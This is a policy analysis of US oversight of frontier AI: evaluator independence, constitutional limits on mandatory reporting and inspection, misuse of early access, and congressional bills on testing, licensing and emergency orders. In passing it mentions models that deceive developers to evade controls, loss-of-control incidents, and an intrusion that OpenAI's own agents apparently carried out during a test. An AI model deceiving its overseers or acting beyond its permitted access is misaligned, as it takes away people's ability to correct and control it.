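Private evaluators face the same conflict when they write their reports. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let embedded evaluators publish their findings. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* on 13 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

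To keep evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors, the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. The ban is a modest restriction, but the monitoring could deter staff from speaking openly to evaluators, which would remove one of the main benefits of embedding them.

Evaluators object that information a company considers secret may be the evidence readers need to judge the risk. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed a letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

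Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve the full text of reports, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. A contract seen by Reuters could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

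Anthropic's exception is hard to defend, because a new evaluator has the least bargaining power and the most need to establish its independence. OpenAI's practice is better, but readers still cannot tell whether a redacted passage would have changed their minds. Sending the complete report to a regulator would help. The company could still redact its secrets from the public version, and an official could check that it had not also removed an embarrassing conclusion.

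### Can a law compel a company to speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply three main standards to laws that compel speech. Laws usually fail strict scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest without reaching much further than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which lets governments require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

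*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the main warning for legislators. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and treated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this probably compelled opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the requirements would likely fail that test. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

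The first important AI case concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the disclosures are commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for regulatory disclosures. But LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that he saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI winning its free-speech claim as the case develops.

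xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argues for the *Zauderer* standard, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. If the court accepts these arguments, legislators will have more room to require public reports about AI.

A free-speech challenge to a requirement to file confidential, factual reports would be weak. Companies already file tax returns and accident reports, and courts rarely treat such duties as a free-speech problem. A requirement to publish an opinion on catastrophic risk is more vulnerable because it resembles the assessments at issue in *NetChoice*. California could reply that *NetChoice* concerned what children might read, whereas a model that breaks into a power company's network does harm by acting. It could add that SB 53 lets each developer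 set its own risk thresholds.

Bernal's reasoning would be less helpful for models that a company uses only internally, since customers cannot choose a model that is not for sale. States that want to know about internal use therefore have a stronger legal position when they require confidential reports, as California does.

### Secrets, searches and the Defense Production Act

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation if it promised to keep a company's data secret and then disclosed them. The company had no such claim for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An AI reporting law should therefore state in advance who may see which information. xAI's trade-secret claim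 against California's AI training data law failed at the preliminary stage because the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer that documented its secrets more precisely might have a stronger claim.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, seldom blocks a properly drafted demand for business records. The agency must have legal authority, and its request must be relevant and reasonably specific. The company must also have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before it can be punished for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on the spot, because the rule gave hotels no such chance.

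A surprise inspection of a developer's offices is harder to justify. Officials generally need consent or a warrant, though a judge can issue an administrative warrant based on a reasonable inspection plan, without evidence of wrongdoing. Courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but in *Patel* the Supreme Court counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation, so a law allowing routine warrantless inspections would be open to constitutional challenge. Congress could avoid most of the problem by providing for administrative warrants. CAISI's current tests rely on consent, though a company that agreed only under threat might argue that its consent was not voluntary.

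The Defense Production Act is a good legal basis for surveying AI developers about supply and reliability, but a weaker one for permanently requiring them to report every large training run. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has been more sceptical of agencies that claim major new powers under old statutes, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

The government could reply that the 2024 draft rule only required companies to report information and did not restrict training. That is a strong defense of a reporting requirement, but it would not help an agency that used the act's information powers to order new tests or delay a release. Those powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, and the maximum penalty for refusing to report is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A statute written for frontier AI would settle the question of authority and could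 set penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### When the state misuses early access

A government that sees a model early can use what it learns against the company, or use the model itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in October 2026 that the administration could restrict a model without meeting a published standard, giving reasons or allowing an appeal. A president could call a model dangerous when the real objection was that its answers were "too woke". Cato reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

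Joe Allen of Protect Democracy raises a related worry about favouritism in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). He writes that the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and has retaliated against an AI company that limited how the government could use its technology. If officials can secretly decide which companies' models move quickly and which customers get them first, outsiders will struggle to tell a security decision from a favour.

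Companies have some recourse to the courts, contrary to Cato's claim that they have none. Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that a judge found the government's blacklisting of the company unlawful. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into suppressing views the officials dislike. But a company has to prove that motive, which is difficult when the government gives no reasons. The export-control statute also exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, leaving mainly constitutional claims.

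The tests themselves create the danger of offensive use. An agency that tests whether a model can find unknown software flaws may end up with a list of them, which it can report to the software's maintainers or keep for its own operations. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, both protects government systems and spies on foreign ones.

Executive Order 14409 aims to give agencies time to examine models for both offensive and defensive uses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three days after signing it, President Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. There is no public evidence that an agency has received a model for testing and then used it in an attack. The framework may forbid this, since the order calls for terms on "use", but outsiders cannot check while the framework remains secret.

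Several safeguards would make misuse harder without giving up the tests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends publishing the criteria for starting a review and for choosing trusted partners. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's powers, which rest on a published law. A common standard would also help companies resist improper requests, because none would have to negotiate with the government alone.

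The same commentary proposes applying long-established security principles, such as giving each person the least access needed and ending that access on a fixed date. It also raises the question of whether 30 days is the minimum time a cyber review needs or just the period the parties could agree on. Publishing how long past tests took would help answer that without revealing their content.

Judicial review would address Cato's objection more directly. The law could require an agency that wants to restrict a model to give the company written reasons within days and defend them before a judge, who would read any classified evidence in private. The restriction could stay in force during the case if suspending it would be dangerous. Companies would still have to reveal some secrets to the court, but judges already handle such material in trade-secret cases.

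The government also needs to keep its testing of models somewhat separate from its buying and using them. RUSI's commentary points out that cooperating early with the government can help a company win contracts, so a company may offer more access than a test requires. Kolt and colleagues list independence among the qualities an agency needs before it receives sensitive reports. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which makes that independence harder to maintain.

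A civilian institute could control access to the model and keep the logs, with NSA specialists joining particular tests. Software flaws found during testing would be reported to the software's maintainers by default, and an official outside the intelligence agencies would have to approve any exception. The NSA would lose some freedom to exploit these flaws, but developers would have less reason to fear that safety tests were also being used to find flaws for attacks.

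## What may a government do with what it learns?

A government that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model can respond in many ways, from telling a few defenders to stopping the next training run. A stronger response does more damage if the finding is wrong, and it needs clearer legal authority. In 2026 the US government restricted who could use new models, though no law had been written for that purpose. Members of Congress drafted several bills that year that would provide one.

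### From a warning to a halt

The mildest response is to warn the people who would have to defend against the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a procedure for reporting capabilities that have ordinary uses but could also threaten public safety. Anyone who finds evidence of such a capability, such as the developer or an outside tester, reports it to a central coordinator. The coordinator passes the important reports to the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and prepare for it, so that they have as much time as possible.

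Security researchers report software flaws in much the same way, but a model's capability usually can't be patched. When Astra found two unknown flaws, the software's maintainers could fix them, but nobody outside OpenAI could change the model's ability to find more. A hospital that heard about that ability could only take general precautions, such as installing updates faster. A warning about biology is even harder to share, because the details that help a defender prepare may also help an attacker.

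Executive Order 14409 created a narrower version of the coordinator, which Just Security describes as an "AI security clearinghouse" where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work together on software vulnerabilities and their repair. A bipartisan bill announced by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) would let developers share information about AI security threats with one another, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour. Neither the order nor the bill would require developers to report a dangerous capability when they first find it, although such early reporting would give defenders the most time.

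Testers can also advise the developer, as CAISI did about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Advice works well when the flaw is easy to fix. If the fix would delay a release or make the product worse, officials may need the power to require it. The European Commission has such a power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

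Delaying a release gives defenders time, but the time is wasted if nobody tells them what to prepare for. A government can make better use of the delay by limiting who can use the model at first, so that power companies and software maintainers get it before attackers do. A larger group is more likely to include someone who leaks access, and companies outside the group are at a disadvantage while they wait.

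A government that refuses release keeps a model from customers, but the developer's staff can still use it and a thief can still steal the weights. Only an order that covers internal use or training addresses those dangers, and such an order could be expensive. At $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $7.2 million a day, though the company could use some of them for other work. A halt would also leave existing checkpoints in place, so officials would still have to check how well the company protected them.

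### What Washington did without a licensing law

The administration's most forceful known action was the export-control directive of 12 June, which barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and its sister model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, identified the sister model as Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and called the ban "chaotic".

The export controls and the suspension of Fable 5 were therefore the same episode. The direct target was foreigners, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in an AI policy newsletter, describes disruption for customers everywhere. One likely reason is that a company may have to switch a model off for everyone if it cannot check each user's citizenship.

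According to the same commentary, the directive apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and officials had not run a formal test or agreed on a threshold for danger. If so, the government's strongest intervention of the year did not result from its own testing programme. The directive also came after the model's release, when customers had begun to rely on it. Transformer adds that the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether the directive was a security decision or an attempt to hurt the company.

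Two weeks later, the government influenced a release before it happened. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted organisations vetted by the federal government (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The earliest of the White House's 28 messages about trusted partners is dated 25 June, which fits this timing, but the messages are still secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that it concerned GPT-5.6. By September, officials were also asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before the American review.

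The executive order states that the scheme is not licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that it is "voluntary" in name only. Officials are not known to have refused a release outright, but they have chosen early customers.

Just Security argues that a mandatory permit scheme would need a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an administration that tried to run one without it. That is probably right about a formal scheme. But the administration could already use the export-control laws against one company at a time, and courts have nothing to review when companies comply with informal requests.

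### The bills in Congress

The federal bills differ most in who tests the models and whether anyone can stop a release. The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Bill | Trigger | Tester | Deadline | Power | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | Dangerous capability, under tests set by a new federal board | NSA | Access at least 21 days before release | Advice only | No preemption reported |
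| American AI Security Act | Models defined by Commerce Department rules | NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | No preemption reported |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Outside auditors | None reported | Disclosure and audits | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years |
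| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties based on revenue and spending | Licensed private verifiers | Report at least every six months | Emergency orders against training, release or internal use | Blocks new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Private verifiers | None reported | Can block dangerous models | Keeps stronger state laws |
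| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Private verifiers | Before release | Release needs approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external deployment | Can block release and limit growth in capabilities | Keeps stronger state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million and revenue of at least $500 million from the system | None; companies report incidents | 15 days after an incident | Can order a slowdown or shutdown | No preemption reported |

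Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would guarantee the government access to models without giving it a veto. Developers would have to hand over a model's weights and the software needed to run it, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The NSA could test the model on its own computers and then offer guidance, which the company could ignore.

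A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model remained on sale without that guidance. The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. A court might set a much higher fine, but a company in a hurry could still choose to risk the minimum and skip the test.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, Roll Call reported. The draft would have made companies disclose more, but it would not have given officials an emergency power like the one in its successor. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been harmed, but it did not cover models that deceive their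 developer to evade the developer's controls.

Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls the bill "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with a "big stick". The July text would have fixed two problems in earlier rules. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer could not stay below it by splitting a project into phases. It also treats loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. If the bill had been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion within 72 hours of concluding that its own agents were responsible.

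Other parts of the July text are weaker. Officials could raise the compute threshold but could not lower it as algorithms improved. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would recommend repairs. A developer would have to answer within 14 days and could be fined for not answering, but not for failing to make the repairs. Later regulations might close that gap. If a verifier found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce.

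The Secretary could then suspend a model's training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to rule. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding based on current facts. Until the final order, the developer could go to court only with a constitutional claim, so a mistaken order could stop a release for six weeks.

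A company that disobeyed an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. That is only slightly more than the $7.2 million a day it would cost to leave 100,000 chips idle, so the fine alone might not deter a company with a large project under way. The threat to individuals is stronger, since anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The July text would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could have sued to overturn any other restriction imposed on those grounds. This provision looks like a response to the episode of 12 June, but it might not have prevented that episode. The bill sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, so officials could have cited a lesser national security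 concern and kept using export controls.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system.

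Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, and would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. By then, companies might have released several more generations of models.

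The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities or development inputs grow, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce because officials can count chips and operations, while a limit on capabilities would need a reliable way to measure them, which METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could not provide. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. This tracking would help establish a measure before anyone had to set a limit.

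The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill would probably not have applied to that intrusion. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

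In September, senators from both parties were discussing another approach, a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test its products. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled what would count as "reasonable", which would determine much of the cost to developers.

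### If the tester misses the deadline

A law that requires a test before release also needs a rule for when the government doesn't finish in time. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed one in a blueprint for federal legislation. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

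In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls this the blueprint's central weakness. The requirement would have the least effect when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests either funding the agency well enough to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it falls behind.

The American AI Security Act combines the two approaches. The NSA would have 30 days and could take 30 more, but the developer could release the model if the government had not finished by then, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Secure AI Act does not address an unfinished test. Since it does not make release depend on the results, the developer could presumably release the model after 21 days. Those 21 days include 15 business days, five fewer than the EU Code's benchmark.

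The releases of September 2026 show how quickly a queue can form. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models that month: one on the 1st, one on the 3rd and three on the 22nd. Suppose each model needed a separate four-week test by one of the agency's two teams, and the companies handed each over 30 days before its planned release. The teams would finish the first two models on time, on 30 August and 1 September. They would finish the third and fourth on 27 and 29 September, several days after their planned release, and could not start the fifth until 27 September.

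| Rule for an unfinished test | Release of the fifth model | Progress of its test |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed after 30 days | 22 September | Not started |
| Release allowed after 30 days and a 30-day extension | 22 October | Three days from completion |
| No release until the test is complete | 25 October | Complete |

In this example, an extension is nearly as good as a rule that forbids release until the test is complete, because the agency has enough staff to clear the queue within two months. With only one team, the agency would finish testing the fifth model on 20 December. The strictest rule would then keep that model off the market for almost three months because of a staff shortage, regardless of the model's capabilities.

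The default also determines who benefits from a weak agency. If a missed deadline means the model is approved, a company can gain by submitting several models together or answering questions slowly. If it means the model is refused, a hostile administration can block a company by leaving its application unread. Congress could change the effect of either rule by cutting the agency's budget, without voting to ban or release a model. The law should at least pause the deadline while a developer withholds access, and require the agency to explain why it is late.

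A better default could depend on what the testers had found so far. If early results showed a serious capability, the release could wait for the full extension. If they showed nothing alarming, the company could start with a small group of customers while testing continued. Starting the tests earlier would help even more. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators could test checkpoints before the company had set a release date, which would leave them less to do at the end.

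### The case for and against licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until a public body approves it. The strongest reason for this is that some harm is irreversible. Khan notes that disclosure and liability would be workable for most of OpenAI's blueprint, but that neither can undo a catastrophe caused by a model that testers had warned against. An agency that can only give advice could not stop the release of such a model.

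The leading developers disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a model's release. OpenAI's blueprint would leave that decision with the developer, whereas Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. A large company may favour a licence that it can obtain and a start-up can't, while a company that expects to be first to release a dangerous model may oppose licensing.

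In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. These arguments support compulsory testing more directly than they support licensing, since a government can require a test without letting the tester forbid release.

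The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that a later administration will use any regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. The events of June support its fear of political misuse but weaken the case for its remedy, because officials restricted Fable 5 without a licensing law. Under current law, officials keep that power, with few published rules to limit it. Licensing would give them another power that is easier to use, so the case for it depends heavily on the limits Congress attaches.

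The Constitution may require some of those limits. If courts treat a model's outputs as protected speech, a rule that forbids release without approval would resemble censorship before publication. It would need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The July text of the FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions. It requires written findings and a fast hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof, but it keeps most claims out of court until the final order.

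Delay is another drawback. Stratfor warns that restricting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. If Chinese open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capability, as UK AISI found, a 60-day review that delayed all of a developer's work would use up about 30 to 50 per cent of its lead. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the developer could keep training its next model during the review. It would be larger if every minor update needed a new licence, so the law has to define which changes require one.

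The hardest problem for a licensing agency is deciding what evidence to require before it approves a model. Tests can rarely show that a model lacks a capability, so an agency that required proof of safety would reject almost every model. If it instead approved any model whose tests found no dangerous capability, it would be relying on weak evidence. The FRONTIER Act's July text sets a more flexible standard by having verifiers decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. But nobody can estimate those benefits or risks very precisely, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

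An emergency power avoids some of this difficulty, because officials have to show a specific danger instead of certifying that none exists. It also leaves most releases alone. But officials can use it before release only if they already know about the danger, so it depends on compulsory testing or prompt disclosure. If they could block models but had no right to see them first, they would mostly intervene after customers had the model, as happened with Fable 5.

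Other proposals would license the company instead of the model. Under a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Companies would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter would let officials judge a company's security and management, which change more slowly than its models. High-risk systems would still need separate approval before release. The framework also regulates board seats, union rights and the ownership of data centres, so it would be hard to pass as a safety measure.

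### State law and the next Congress

A federal law could replace state laws or set a minimum that states may exceed. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that only a single law overriding the states would help, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum. Khan warns that replacing state laws early could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now, because Congress can override those laws on the day a bill takes effect, while federal testing methods and qualified auditors may take years to develop. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal equivalent is working.

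Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would all leave stronger state laws in place, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

President Trump could still veto a bill. He said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, Reuters reported. AP expects a difficult fight even with help from sceptical Republicans. If every member voted and Democrats stayed united, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.
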